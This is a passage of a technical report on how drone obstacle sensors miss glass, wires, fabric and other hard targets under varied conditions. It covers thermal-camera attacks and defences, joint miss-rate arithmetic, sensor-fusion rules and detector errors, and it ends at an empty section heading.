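Insulation also hides heat by slowing its flow from inside, so the outer surface settles near air temperature even when the object beneath is hot. A designer who expects an industrial steam pipe to stand out should check whether it is insulated, and whether the insulation has a shiny metal jacket, in which case both effects apply.

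### Window glass and thin plastic

Bhupathiraju and colleagues explain that ordinary glass lets visible light through but blocks long-wave infrared, so thermal cameras need lenses made of germanium or similar materials. A thermal camera pointed at a pane of glass therefore records the pane's surface and the reflections on it, but nothing behind it.

A thermal camera could help the hypothetical drone that hit a sheet of glass in the courtyard, because its image would show a smooth patch in place of the garden behind the glass. Suppose the pane has an emissivity of 0.85, is at the same temperature as the hedge beside it, and reflects part of the sky that looks 20 °C colder. Its contrast with the hedge is then 0.15 × −20 = −3 °C, which is easy to record. If the pane instead reflects a courtyard wall at the hedge's temperature, the contrast is zero. The missing detail may still reveal the glass,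 but only if the software treats a smooth patch as a possible obstacle. A thermal image alone also does not give the distance to the patch.

Thin plastic film can be harder to detect, because some plastics, such as the polyethylene in bags and greenhouse covers, let much of the thermal infrared radiation through. *Evaluation of Dust Deposition on Parabolic Trough Collectors* explains that the absorbed, reflected and transmitted shares of radiation add up to 1. A surface also emits as well as it absorbs. If a film transmits 80%, only the remaining 20% can create a contrast. If that 20% is 15% emitted and 5% reflected, a film that is 4 °C warmer than the background and reflects surroundings 4 °C colder than the background has a contrast of (0.15 × 4) − (0.05 × 4) = 0.4 °C. The camera mostly records the scene behind the film, as an ordinary camera does through clean glass.

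These percentages are made up for the example, and real ones depend on the plastic and its thickness. Anyone who expects to fly near greenhouses or sheeted scaffolding should hold samples of the material used there in front of the camera they will fly with, with something warm behind them.

### Crossover at dawn and dusk

Most obstacles a drone meets have no heat source. Poles, parked cranes, branches and cables stay near air temperature, and they stand out in a thermal image because they warm and cool at different rates from their background. A steel bridge heats quickly in the morning sun and cools quickly after sunset, while the river below hardly changes. Twice a day the two reach the same temperature, which is called thermal crossover, and the bridge fades from the image before reappearing with its contrast reversed.

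Felton, Gurton and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of the Inversion Periods for Polarimetric and Conventional Long-wave IR (LWIR)*, measured the effect on two parked military vehicles in New Jersey. They took an image every ten minutes from 12 to 15 May, from a tower about half a kilometre away. On 13 May, the first vehicle matched the grass at 07:00, 10:00 and 23:00, and the trees at 08:00 and 21:00. None of these times was exactly at sunrise (about 05:00) or sunset (about 20:00), and a vehicle lost against the grass could still be visible against the trees.

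Crossovers affected the contrast for up to two hours at a time. The second vehicle, parked at an angle, had low thermal contrast from midnight until 09:00 on 13 May. Keeping a drone on the ground for half an hour around dawn would not have covered most of that period.

Felton and colleagues compared average brightness over a region, so parts of a vehicle may have remained visible even when the averages matched. Their contrast measure has no units because they rescaled each image by its own spread of brightness. Their results are better for identifying when contrast disappears than for estimating how many degrees of temperature difference remain.

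The normal thermal contrast between natural obstacles and their background can be small. Krusinger, in *The Relation Between Isolated Tree Brightness Temperature and Grass Background Brightness Temperature*, measured evergreen trees against cut grass and found a difference of 4 to 5 °C in February and March but only 1 to 2 °C in July. At night, the contrast shrank as long-wave radiation from the sky increased, which is usually a sign of cloud. A thermal system that passed its tests on clear nights in late winter could therefore have much less contrast to detect on a cloudy night in July.

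In a larger study, *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) tested software that looks for drones in thermal video. The software missed 65.3% of drones labelled as having crossover and 37.7% of those without it, which suggests that crossover makes detection harder. The miss rate also varied with the background, from 12% in scenes with water to 22% against sky and 68% in urban scenes. These targets were drones, many only a few pixels wide, so the percentages don't apply to a crane or a wall. Lenhard and colleagues also caution that they could not fully separate crossover from other features of the targets and scenes.

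One partial remedy is to record polarisation, the direction in which the radiation's waves vibrate. Smooth artificial surfaces polarise heat radiation differently from leaves and grass. Felton and colleagues found that at least part of a vehicle usually kept its polarisation contrast when its thermal contrast had gone. Clouds and a truck parked nearby reduced the polarisation contrast because each added reflected radiation. A polarisation camera therefore also has blind spots, but many of them occur at different times from a thermal camera's.

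### Rain, fog and snow

The air between the obstacle and the camera absorbs and scatters part of the radiation and emits some of its own. *Effects of Ambient Temperature and Relative Humidity on Subsurface Defect Detection* gives the full equation, in which the air transmits a fraction *τ* of the object's emitted and reflected radiation and adds its own emission in proportion to 1 − *τ*. At a given distance, the air's emission is the same for the obstacle and for a background just behind it, so it cancels when the two are compared, leaving the original contrast multiplied by *τ*.

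Peck and Lacombe list typical losses over 100 m. The last column shows what would be left of a 5 °C contrast.

| Weather | Loss over 100 m | Contrast left from 5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Rain at 8 mm per hour | 10% | 4.5 °C |
| Light to moderate radiation fog | 25% | 3.75 °C |
| Moderate snowstorm | 55% | 2.25 °C |
| Heavy advection fog | 95% | 0.25 °C |

Distance changes the result a great deal, because the loss compounds along the path. In the heavy fog, 5% of the radiation gets through 100 m, but about 45% gets through 27 m, the distance the hypothetical delivery drone needs to stop from 15 m/s. At 27 m, its camera would still measure 2.2 °C of the original 5 °C.

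This helps reconcile two views of thermal cameras in fog. When thick fog settled on the site in New Jersey, Felton and colleagues lost all contrast over a half-kilometre path for more than two hours. *Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions* (Rivera Velázquez, Khoudour and colleagues, 2022) presents thermal imaging as a complement to the other sensors on self-driving cars when harsh weather degrades them. Some of those researchers work at ADASKY, which makes thermal cameras, but the claim is plausible over the much shorter distances at which a car has to brake. A claim that a thermal camera works in fog therefore means little unless it specifies the type of fog and the distance.

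Wet weather can also remove thermal contrast at the surfaces themselves. Felton and colleagues saw contrast rise and fall as light rain came and went, because the rain wetted every surface and made them all appear equally warm. The 10% loss in the table therefore understates the effect rain can have, since an obstacle with a contrast of 5 °C when dry may have far less when wet, even before that loss is applied.

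### Thin obstacles, resolution and noise

So far the obstacle has been large enough to fill whole pixels, but a wire usually isn't. If a camera has 640 pixels across a 50-degree field of view, each pixel covers 0.078 degrees, or about 6.8 cm at a distance of 50 m. A wire 1 cm thick fills about 15% of that width, and the background fills the rest. The pixel averages the two, so a wire 1 °C warmer than its background raises the reading by only 0.15 °C.

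Camera makers specify a "noise-equivalent temperature difference", the temperature difference that produces a signal as large as a pixel's random flicker. It is commonly about 0.05 °C for an uncooled camera of the kind small drones carry. The table compares the wire with that figure.

| Distance | Pixel width | Share filled by wire | Contrast left from 1 °C | Contrast divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
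| 10 m | 1.4 cm | 73% | 0.73 °C | 15 |
| 27 m | 3.7 cm | 27% | 0.27 °C | 5 |
| 50 m | 6.8 cm | 15% | 0.15 °C | 3 |
| 100 m | 13.6 cm | 7% | 0.07 °C | 1.5 |

At 27 m, the hypothetical drone has a signal five times the noise. But the wire may straddle two pixels, which halves the signal in each, and lens blur weakens it a little more. The sensor's elements also take time to warm and cool, so moving objects leave a trail, as Lenhard and colleagues saw in one of their datasets. If the elements need 10 milliseconds and the drone turns at 30 degrees per second, the image smears across almost four pixels.

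Unlike a small round object, a wire crosses many pixels in a line. Software that averages along 100 of those pixels reduces random noise by a factor of ten, so it can find a wire too faint to detect in any single pixel. Averaging doesn't help with fixed stripes in the image or with clutter in the scene. If leaves and grass behind the wire differ from one another by 1 or 2 °C, a line with a contrast of 0.15 °C is hard to pick out even with a perfect camera.

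The same wire can be easy to detect against a clear sky. On Peck and Lacombe's cold morning, a cable in a matt plastic sheath at air temperature would have been about 28 °C warmer than the sky behind it. Even if the cable filled only 15% of a pixel, that pixel would appear about 4 °C warmer than the surrounding sky. This matters for the two delivery drones that hit cables while climbing from gardens, because an upward-looking thermal camera might work well on a clear night but badly under low cloud. With a downward-looking camera, the background would be a lawn at nearly the same temperature as the cable.

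Crossovers also last longer for thin objects. Suppose the temperature contrast between an obstacle and its background changes by 2 °C per hour as it passes through zero. For a wall that fills whole pixels, the signal stays below the 0.05 °C noise for about 3 minutes. The wire at 50 m must differ from its background by 0.34 °C to produce the same signal, so its signal stays below the noise for about 20 minutes. Useful detection requires a signal several times the noise, which lengthens both periods.

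Testing a thermal camera with a warm mannequin or a parked car gives almost no information about how well it detects wires. Any detection distance has to be reported with the object's width and its thermal contrast on the day of the test.

### How the camera alters its own picture

A thermal sensor typically records each pixel as a 14- or 16-bit number, which allows thousands of levels. Most detection software takes 8-bit images with only 256 levels, so the camera has to compress the range. If it spreads a scene from 0 to 25 °C evenly over 256 levels, each level covers about 0.1 °C, and the wire's 0.15 °C contrast is just large enough to register. If an object at 100 °C enters the view, the range widens, each level covers about 0.4 °C, and the wire no longer shows up.

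To limit this, cameras adjust contrast from frame to frame, giving more brightness levels to the most common temperatures in the scene. *Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras* (2020) describes how sensors darken the image as hot objects move into view. In one sequence that Lenhard and colleagues examined, tracking software lost a drone when the brightness of the whole image jumped, although the drone was still visible in the following frames. Because the signal was in the data, this was a recognition miss, though the camera's own processing seems to have triggered it.

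A designer can switch off the automatic adjustment and set a fixed temperature range for the whole flight, but anything hotter or colder than that range then appears solid white or black. *Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras* describes a method that estimates the brightness changes from the video and corrects them afterwards, even without access to the camera. This cannot recover detail that the camera has already discarded, so a drone maker is better off with a camera that also supplies the unadjusted data.

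Thermal cameras also drift as they warm up and need frequent recalibration, usually every 2 to 5 minutes according to Bhupathiraju and colleagues. Many cameras recalibrate by closing a small shutter in front of the sensor, which gives every pixel the same target but interrupts the picture. If the interruption lasts half a second, a drone at 15 m/s flies 7.5 m without a new thermal image. The planner needs a signal when this happens, because if the camera repeats its last frame, the software may treat the path as clear based on an old image.

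Some thermal cameras have no shutter and recalibrate from the scene itself. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, a review, describes Teledyne FLIR's Tura, which the company calls the first thermal camera module to meet the car industry's ASIL-B safety level. A camera without a shutter doesn't have to pause to recalibrate, but its correction depends on what is in view.

A low frame rate has a similar effect to a pause. Lenhard and colleagues note that cameras under export restrictions often run below 9 frames per second. At 9 frames per second, a drone flying at 15 m/s covers 1.7 m between pictures.

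### Hot objects and the NDSS 2026 study

Bhupathiraju and colleagues, led from the University of Florida, presented their study of these internal processes at NDSS 2026, a computer security conference. They tested three cameras used in autonomous vehicles and drones: the FLIR Boson, the InfiRay T2S and the FPV XK-C130. A strong heat source in view could disturb each of three stages of this processing.

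A hot object can distort a thermal image in three ways. First, in scenes with widely varying temperatures, contrast adjustment can fall back to an even spread of brightness levels, and a very hot object then pushes everything else toward the dark end. Second, recalibration can treat lasting heat as drift in the camera and over-correct for it, leaving a false shape in the picture after the hot object has gone, until a later recalibration clears it. Third, reflections inside the lens can put a faint copy of a hot object elsewhere in the image, and thermal lenses preserve the copy's outline better than ordinary lenses do.

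The team first added these effects to images from a public driving dataset and ran three detectors on them. They scored each detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false boxes. For pedestrians, the best detector's score fell from 0.73 to below 0.1. The other two detectors' scores also fell below 0.1, but from only 0.35 and 0.30.

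The researchers then ran outdoor tests on a ground robot and on a car at 40 km/h. Without the heat source, the detectors found a crossing pedestrian at least 96% of the time. With the heat source in view of the moving car, they missed the pedestrian in every Boson image, in 93 to 100% of T2S images, and in 43 to 78% of XK-C130 images. The XK-C130 may have done better because its maker uses a different contrast method. The Boson result needs a caveat because the researchers chose a camera setting for the outdoor pedestrian tests that imitated a scene with widely varying temperatures. But such scenes are not rare. At one plausible setting, between 19% and 61% of the images in three public thermal datasets met the condition for the fallback.

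False shapes left by recalibration also fooled the detectors on the moving car, in at least 55% of cases with the Boson and at least 92% with the T2S. Lens reflections produced false pedestrians in up to 100% of stationary tests, but in only 24 to 76% of tests with the robot moving at walking pace.

Adding a colour camera did not solve the problem. The team tested two models that combine colour and thermal images, and left the colour images unaltered. The pedestrian scores, originally at least 0.94, still dropped by 0.80 for one model and 0.31 for the other. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, notes that driving systems often give thermal detections more weight when the colour image fades. At night, a vehicle may therefore rely on its thermal camera just when the colour image is least useful for catching thermal errors.

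The University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked* describes tests that involved no drone flights. The team used a small heat source, mostly within a few metres of the camera, and a drone at cruising height will rarely be that close to anything hot. Larger hot surfaces could have the same effect from further away, according to the paper, which also lists sunlight and vehicle exhausts as natural triggers. Any drone that flies by day will sometimes have the sun in view. How often the effect hides a real obstacle in flight is unknown, but a maker could find out fairly cheaply by logging unadjusted thermal data on ordinary flights.

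The researchers also built a defence for each weakness. The first keeps extreme hot spots out of the contrast calculation, the second stops recalibration from shifting a pixel too far, and the third dims the places where lens reflections are expected. With the first defence, a detector found a pedestrian next to the heat source in 96% of images at 20 m and in all of them at 10 m and 5 m. The other two removed every false shape in the team's outdoor tests.

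These results are good, but the team tested the defences only on the ground, against disturbances it created itself. The third defence could dim a real obstacle that stands where a reflection is expected. All three change processing that normally runs inside the camera, so a drone maker may depend on the camera's manufacturer to install them. The team informed the manufacturers and was still waiting for a response when it wrote the paper. None of the three would reveal the warm metal housing from the first example, because the camera receives the same radiation from the housing as from its background, before any processing begins.

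## Checking the other sensors and the suite as a whole

A warm metal housing that matches its background in a thermal image may be easy for another sensor to detect, depending on how that sensor measures distance. Stereo cameras use light already in the scene, while lidar, radar, ultrasound and most short-range infrared sensors send out their own signal. Each method relies on some property of the object and fails without it.

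### Stereo cameras

Stereo software has to match a detail in one picture with the same detail in the other before it can calculate the distance *Z*:

*Z* = *f* · *b* / *d*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *b* the spacing between the cameras and *d* the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 500 pixels and cameras 10 cm apart, a detail shifts by 16.7 pixels at 3 m but only 2.5 pixels at 20 m. An error of half a pixel changes the result by about 9 cm at 3 m and about 4 m at 20 m.

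A blank wall has no details for the software to match between the two cameras' images, and a repeated pattern can make it match the wrong ones. For example, if a fence is 3 m away and its wires are 6 cm apart, its pattern repeats every 10 pixels. If the software matches each wire with its neighbour, the measured shift between the images drops from 16.7 to 6.7 pixels and the fence seems to be 7.5 m away. A horizontal wire looks the same along its whole length, so the software can't determine which points match when the cameras are mounted side by side. A mirror 4 m ahead produces a sharp image of the drone that appears to be 8 m away.

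Two cameras that take pictures at the same instant can measure the distance to a van crossing the drone's path, but a planner that treats its map as fixed will steer around where the van was. A van travelling at 10 m/s moves 3 m in the 0.3 seconds the hypothetical delivery drone takes to react.

### Lidar and short-range infrared

Lidar measures distance by multiplying a pulse's travel time by the speed of light and halving the result. A wall 27 m away returns the pulse after 180 billionths of a second. Matt surfaces scatter light in all directions, so some of it reaches the sensor, but glass and mirrors scatter little. *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans Through Plane Optimization* (2024) explains that when a pulse bounces off glass, hits another object and comes back, the sensor places that object on the far side of the glass.

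A pulse aimed at a pane can therefore give the right distance, the distance to something behind the pane, a false point or nothing (*3DRef*, 2024). The false points can build up into "phantom" walls on the map, which robots then avoid. The result depends partly on the pane's tilt, material and thickness, according to *TOPGN* (2024), which presents a method for finding transparent obstacles with lidar.

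Dark objects return less light. When a surface fills the beam, the returned light is proportional to the surface's reflectivity divided by the square of its distance, so a surface that reflects 2.5% can be detected only half as far away as one that reflects 10%. A wire fills only part of the beam, and that part shrinks with distance, so its signal fades even faster.

Many short-range infrared sensors also time reflected light, but over only a few metres. DJI's *MATRICE 30 SERIES User Manual* (2022) gives a range of 0.1 to 10 m and limits the sensor to large, diffuse obstacles that reflect more than 10% of the light, which makes water a poor target. In October 2024, a DJI M300 surveying about 1 m above the Thames dropped into the river after its pilot paused the mission. Nobody established the cause, but *Vision Systems*, from the British aviation safety reporting programme CHIRP, suggests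 that the drone's infrared and air-pressure readings of its height disagreed.

CHIRP also found the M300 manual confusing because it specifies "reflective" obstacles but warns about "highly reflective" surfaces. The statements are compatible because the first is about the infrared sensor and the second is about the cameras. But a mirror is a bad target for both because it reflects nearly all the light, usually away from the sensor. Reflectivity above 10% therefore helps only if the surface also scatters light.

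### Radar and ultrasound

A common type of small radar transmits a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the transmitted frequency has risen further, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. If the frequency rises by 20 MHz per microsecond, the difference for an object 27 m away is 3.6 MHz.

Metal reflects radio waves strongly, but thin plastic reflects them only weakly. *Saranga* compared a car radar, a lidar, a depth camera and ultrasound on obstacles 1 m away. The radar failed to detect thin plastic film, while ultrasound averaged 89.3% accuracy across glass, film, a black sheet, fog, snow and darkness.

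Radar can also misjudge the distance to a power line when it points at the line from an angle. *Omnidirectional Solid-State mmWave Radar Perception for UAV Power Line Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes a test in which a drone hovered in front of a power line and slowly turned. While the radar pointed within about 30 degrees of square-on to the line, it detected roughly the nearest point. At larger angles, the detected point moved toward the place where the radar was aimed. If the line is 10 m away and the radar points 60 degrees from square-on, that place is 20 m away. The drone could then overestimate its distance from the line by several metres, which is dangerous if it is drifting sideways.

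Radar products also differ greatly in what they can detect. Wingtra's *Obstacle avoidance* describes a survey drone whose nose radar will probably detect cranes and buildings but miss wires and vegetation. The radar can only separate objects that are at least 30 degrees apart, or about 14 m apart at a distance of 27 m. DJI claims that the radar on one of its drones detects a 12.5 mm power line at 36 m.

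Ultrasound works like lidar but at the speed of sound, so an echo from 3 m takes about 17 milliseconds. Soft cloth returns a weaker echo than glass, and thin wires return very little. Müller, Kartsch and colleagues (2024) found in *BatDeck* that noise from the propeller motors also affects the readings on a palm-sized drone. Their drone flew an average of 136 m before crashing in a course with transparent and reflective obstacles. Ultrasound's short range limits its use on larger drones. With only 1 m of warning, as in the *Saranga* comparison, the hypothetical drone could stop from a speed of at most 2 m/s.

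### Limits in the manufacturers' manuals

Skydio (2026) warns in the July manual for its X10 that the drone "can't see certain visually challenging obstacles". It tells pilots not to fly near thin branches, power lines, ropes, netting, chain-link fencing or anything else less than 1.3 cm thick. Obstacle avoidance may also degrade near windows, mirrors and still water more than 58 cm wide. The X10 avoids only stationary objects, and it switches avoidance off during launch and landing. Pilots must disable avoidance to fly in rain.

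The X10's cameras sense obstacles up to 20 m away, and it flies at up to 16 m/s with avoidance on. If it took 0.3 seconds to react at that speed, it would have to brake at 8.4 m/s² to stop within 20 m. Tilting to its stated maximum of 40 degrees would give about 8.2 m/s² in level flight, and air resistance would add some braking. The drone can also steer around an obstacle, but at top speed it has almost no room to stop if it detects one late.

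Skydio adds plain walls, glossy surfaces, dust and smoke to the list for its R10, which also flies indoors. Smoke can also disable the visual navigation the R10 uses to hold position, so a pilot who expects it to stop and hover when it can't see obstacles may see it drift instead.

DJI's Matrice 400 carries stereo cameras, lidar, radar and a downward infrared sensor. In its manual, DJI (2025) warns that the cameras cannot accurately identify tower cranes, power lines or cable-stayed bridges, and that they fail near surfaces that are plain, mirror-like or covered in a repeated pattern. The lidar and radar may miss dark lines less than 12 mm thick, thin brown branches, fast-moving objects, and power lines that run at an angle while the drone climbs or descends. This last warning is relevant because Amazon's MK30, though a different aircraft, hit two cables while climbing.

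DJI also publishes ranges for the Matrice 400:

| Sensor | Target | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating lidar | Surface reflecting 10%, in light of 100,000 lux | 100 m |
| Rotating lidar | 21.6 mm power line, in light of 10,000 lux | 35 m |
| Radar | 21.6 mm power line | 50 m |
| Radar | 12.5 mm power line | 36 m |
| Downward infrared | Surface reflecting more than 10% | 8 m |

The lidar's power-line figure is for 10,000 lux, which is closer to an overcast day than to direct sun, at roughly 100,000 lux. According to the manual, the lidar also performs worse when the drone flies toward the sun.

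DJI states that the Matrice 400 can sense both main lines and 12 mm distribution lines at up to 17 m/s. A drone with the same reaction time and brakes as the hypothetical drone would need 34 m to stop from that speed, just under the radar's 36 m range. But the radar function is unavailable in some countries, so operators there have the same model without the sensor that has the longest stated range for power lines.

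The Mavic 4 Pro, a smaller DJI drone, also has cameras and a forward lidar, but they provide less redundancy than the specification suggests. The cameras need at least 0.1 lux, and DJI says the lidar does not work properly in bright light, so the drone depends on its cameras by day and its lidar in near-total darkness. DJI gives the lidar's night range as 25 m for surfaces that reflect more than 10% of light. *Obstacle Avoidance*, an article on Space.com, instead gives thresholds of 40% reflectivity and 2.5 cm for lidar on DJI drones, and adds that the lidar can't identify wires, glass or snow. The 40% figure may apply to thin objects, but the article gives no source for it.

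A warning in a manual shows that the manufacturer knows about a weakness, or at least doesn't want to be liable for it. Skydio excludes crashes into thin obstacles from its warranty, so its warning protects the company as well as the drone. The warning doesn't give a miss rate or distinguish a sensor miss from a recognition miss, and a 1.3 cm threshold doesn't guarantee that the drone will detect a 1.4 cm cable.

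The lack of a warning proves even less, because the manufacturer may never have tested that object. A stated range and speed are more useful, since a buyer can hang up the same kind of wire and check them. Skydio's warning is still reason enough for an operator whose routes cross thin wires not to rely on the X10's obstacle avoidance there, unless a test shows that it works.

### Does the thermal camera steer the drone?

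Manufacturers use "infrared" to describe both thermal cameras and some obstacle sensors. DJI's infrared sensing system sends out light and measures the reflection, at wavelengths far shorter than those a thermal camera receives. A drone can therefore have a thermal camera and infrared obstacle sensing that doesn't use it.

That seems to be how the X10 works. Skydio lists six visible-light cameras under obstacle sensing and describes the thermal camera separately, as part of the package on the drone's nose. The manual doesn't explicitly say that avoidance ignores thermal images, and it says they are available for "mission execution" as well as viewing. But it also warns that low light impairs avoidance unless the drone has an attachment called NightSense, and darkness would matter much less if avoidance used the thermal camera.

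DJI's list of sensing equipment for the Matrice 400 contains no thermal camera. The Matrice 4T manual (DJI, 2025) lists the gimbal camera separately from the vision and infrared sensing systems. These documents do not support the claim by Bhupathiraju and colleagues that DJI and Skydio drones use thermal cameras to avoid obstacles, at least for these models. An operator should assume that the thermal image goes only to the screen, and that the drone may fly into a pole that is clearly visible there.

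A buyer who needs to know whether the thermal camera helps the drone detect obstacles can ask the manufacturer in writing, then fly the drone slowly toward a warm, soft target in complete darkness. If the drone stops, the buyer can repeat the flight with the thermal lens covered. If it no longer stops, the thermal camera was probably contributing.

### Finding blind spots that sensors share

The table rates how well each sensor detects six materials. For smoke, it rates how well the sensor detects an obstacle behind the smoke. Entries in italics are inferred from physics, and the others are based on a published test or a manufacturer's stated limit. The table omits thermal cameras because their results depend on the background and time of day.

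| Material | Stereo | Lidar | Short-range infrared | Radar | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean glass | Poor | Poor | Poor | *Fair if face-on* | Good at 1 m |
| Thin wire | Poor | Poor if dark | Poor | Varies by model and angle | *Poor* |
| Mesh | Poor | *Fair* | *Poor* | *Fair if metal, poor if plastic* | *Poor* |
| Polished metal | Poor | Poor if tilted | Poor if tilted | *Poor if tilted* | *Poor if tilted* |
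| Fabric | Poor if plain | Poor if dark | Poor if dark | *Poor if thin and dry* | *Fair* |
| Smoke | Poor | *Poor* | *Poor* | *Good* | *Fair* |

You can check a particular drone by crossing out the columns for sensors it doesn't have, or that don't work at the time of day it will fly. A row left with only poor entries indicates a common-cause miss, in which one property of an object defeats several sensors at once. For example, stereo cameras, lidar and short-range infrared all rely on light, so clean glass can defeat all three. Ultrasound can detect the glass, but only at close range.

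The conditions in the cells can also occur together. A thin, dry sheet of plain black cloth gives the stereo pair no detail, returns little light to the lidar or infrared sensor, and lets most of the radar's radio waves through. Each of these four sensors can detect some fabrics, but all four may miss this one.

All five sensors can miss a smooth metal sheet. If the sheet is tilted by 20 degrees, it deflects light, radio waves and sound by 40 degrees, so from 5 m away the reflection passes about 4 m to the side of the drone. The stereo pair measures the distance to whatever the sheet reflects instead of to the sheet itself. Real sheets often have edges, rivets and dirt that return some signal, so the sensors can sometimes detect them. Still, adding a different type of sensor does not necessarily remove a weakness that the others share.

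### Calculating the joint miss rate

Multiplying the miss rates of two sensors gives the rate at which both fail only if their misses are independent. They are far from independent, because some objects are difficult for both sensors to detect.

Suppose that each of two sensors misses 1% of ordinary objects and 50% of a difficult class, such as glass, which makes up 2% of encounters. Within each class, a miss by one sensor doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. Each sensor's overall miss rate is

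(0.98 × 0.01) + (0.02 × 0.50) = 1.98%

Multiplying 1.98% by itself predicts that both will miss 0.04% of objects. Calculating each class separately gives the true figure:

(0.98 × 0.01²) + (0.02 × 0.50²) = 0.51%

That is about 13 times higher. In 10,000 encounters, the drone would miss 51 objects instead of 4, and 50 of the 51 would be in the difficult class. Even 0.51% may be too low. If both sensors miss the same half of the difficult objects, because the same panes are clean and tilted, the joint miss rate rises to about 1%.

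A third identical sensor would lower the joint miss rate only from 0.51% to 0.25%, while multiplying the three sensors' miss rates would give less than 0.001%. It is better to replace the second sensor with one that handles the difficult class well, even if that sensor is worse overall, so a buyer who compares sensors by overall accuracy would choose the wrong one. If the replacement misses 5% of ordinary objects and 10% of difficult ones, its own miss rate is 5.1%, more than twice that of the sensor it replaces, but the pair misses only 0.15% of objects.

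For this calculation, an engineer needs results for each difficult material, preferably with both sensors recording the same encounters, and an estimate of how often the drone will meet that material on its routes. A supplier's overall miss rate doesn't provide enough information.

### Combining the sensors

The 0.51% figure also assumes that the drone reacts when either sensor reports an obstacle. Combining readings from several sensors is called sensor fusion, and the rule the designer chooses for this affects both missed obstacles and false stops.

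To compare the rules, suppose each sensor has a 0.1% chance of a false report in any second of clear flight, independently of the other. Under a confidence-weighted rule, the drone reacts to one strong report or two weak ones. Suppose 10% of false reports are strong, compared with 90% of correct reports of ordinary objects and 50% of correct reports of difficult objects.

| The drone reacts when | Obstacles missed | False stops per 10-minute flight |
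|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.51% | 1.2 |
| Both sensors report an obstacle | 3.45% | 0.0006 |
| The weighted evidence is strong enough | 1.20% | 0.12 |

If both sensors must detect an object before the drone stops, false stops fall to about one in 1,700 flights, but the drone misses 75% of difficult objects. A sensor added to detect glass then can't stop the drone when the lidar misses the glass. False stops will be more common than the table shows if dust or low sun triggers both sensors at once.

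Reacting to either sensor misses the fewest obstacles, but it causes more than one false stop per flight, which is hard to accept. A false stop wastes time and battery, and a sudden one can be dangerous if another drone is close behind. The Space.com article describes a pilot switching avoidance off because it kept interfering with a flight among trees. A drone with too many false stops may therefore fly with no obstacle avoidance.

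Wingtra's drone has to limit false alarms with only one sensor. Its radar detects objects from 100 m, but its measurements have an uncertainty of about 20 m at a distance of 90 m, so the drone waits until it is closer before deciding whether to turn back. Wingtra still warns users of its test version about a small risk that false detections will send the drone home unexpectedly. Waiting also leaves less distance for turning back, since a drone flying at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m during each half-second of confirmation.

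Weighting by confidence is a reasonable compromise if the confidence scores are reliable. One method starts from even odds and adds the log-odds from each sensor, much as *OA-MPPI* does with successive frames. If ultrasound gives a 90% probability that there is a pane ahead and lidar gives 5%, the log-odds are +2.2 and −2.9. They add up to about −0.7, or a probability of 32%, so a drone with a threshold of 50% flies into the glass. The lidar's figure is too low because its pulse went through the pane. If the designer allows for this and treats a clear lidar path as weak evidence against a pane, with a probability of 40%, the combined probability becomes 86% and the drone stops.

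*GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures both how much glass its system maps and how much open space the system wrongly blocks. Reporting both is good practice, because a system could cover all the glass by marking every path as blocked. The system combines camera and lidar evidence and checks each proposed pane before adding it to the map. In nine building-scale scenes, the panoramic version covered 85% of the glass, and the remaining 15% is a lot for a drone to leave undetected.

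## Finding out how a trained detector treats unfamiliar objects

The hypothetical drone that flew into the shoe-shaped balloon had a sharp picture of it, but its detector gave the balloon too low a score. An engineer who wants to know how a detector will treat such objects has to look at the steps between the image and the final list of boxes.

### What happens to an object that has no class

A typical detector first marks regions of the image that might contain an object. For each region, it calculates a score for every class it knows, for example 0.3 for balloon and 0.05 for helicopter. The software discards every region whose best score is below the threshold. Where several remaining regions overlap, it usually keeps only the one with the highest score. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) report in *FindMeIfYouCan* that the first stage usually produces about 1,000 predictions per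 image. The planner receives only the few that remain after these steps.

Engineers usually set the score threshold to get the best results on familiar test objects, so it isn't tuned for unfamiliar ones. The detector misses an unfamiliar object if no region covers it or if all its scores fall below the threshold.

The training data can make this worse. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) distinguishes objects that appear unlabelled in the training pictures from objects that never appear in them. A detector learns to ignore the unlabelled ones. If many pictures of approaching aircraft also contain an unlabelled crane, training rewards the network for treating cranes as background. For obstacle avoidance, that is arguably worse than never having shown it a crane. Networks also have trouble with objects they have not learned to ignore, because they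 easily confuse unknown objects with their background class, according to *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022).

The opposite mistake is to give the object a wrong label. A network with a fixed list of classes has to choose from that list, often with high confidence, as *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) explains. The software may also find the object but draw its outline badly.

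### Which mistakes matter for avoidance

| What happens to the object | What the raw output contains | Effect on avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| No region covers it | Nothing at that place | The drone does not react |
| Its scores are too low | A box below the threshold | The drone does not react |
| It gets a wrong label | A box with the wrong class | Often harmless |
| It gets a poor outline | A box that is too small or off-centre | The drone may steer into the uncovered part |

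Labelling a balloon as a helicopter makes no difference if the planner avoids everything that has a box. The label matters when other software relies on it. Suppose the drone estimates distance from the usual size of the labelled class, and the detector labels a model aircraft with a 2 m wingspan as a light aircraft with an 11 m wingspan. The software then overestimates the distance by a factor of 5.5, so it places a model aircraft 40 m away at 220 m. A drone flying at 15 m/s would reach a stationary object 40 m away in under 3 seconds, but the software would calculate almost 15. A wrong label can also mislead a planner that predicts movement. For instance, if the detector labels a crane's hook as a bird, the planner might predict that it will fly out of the way.

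An inaccurate bounding box is more dangerous when the object is large. If the box covers only the left half of a 40 m crane jib and the planner routes the drone 5 m to the right of the box, the drone flies into the other half.

The final output doesn't show whether an ignored object had a low score or no box at all, so the engineer should save the raw predictions during tests. These would include the balloon's box, with its score of 0.3. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 would keep that box but would also let through more false ones. If the raw predictions contain no box where the object is, lowering the threshold won't make the detector report it.

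### Early tests on aircraft detectors

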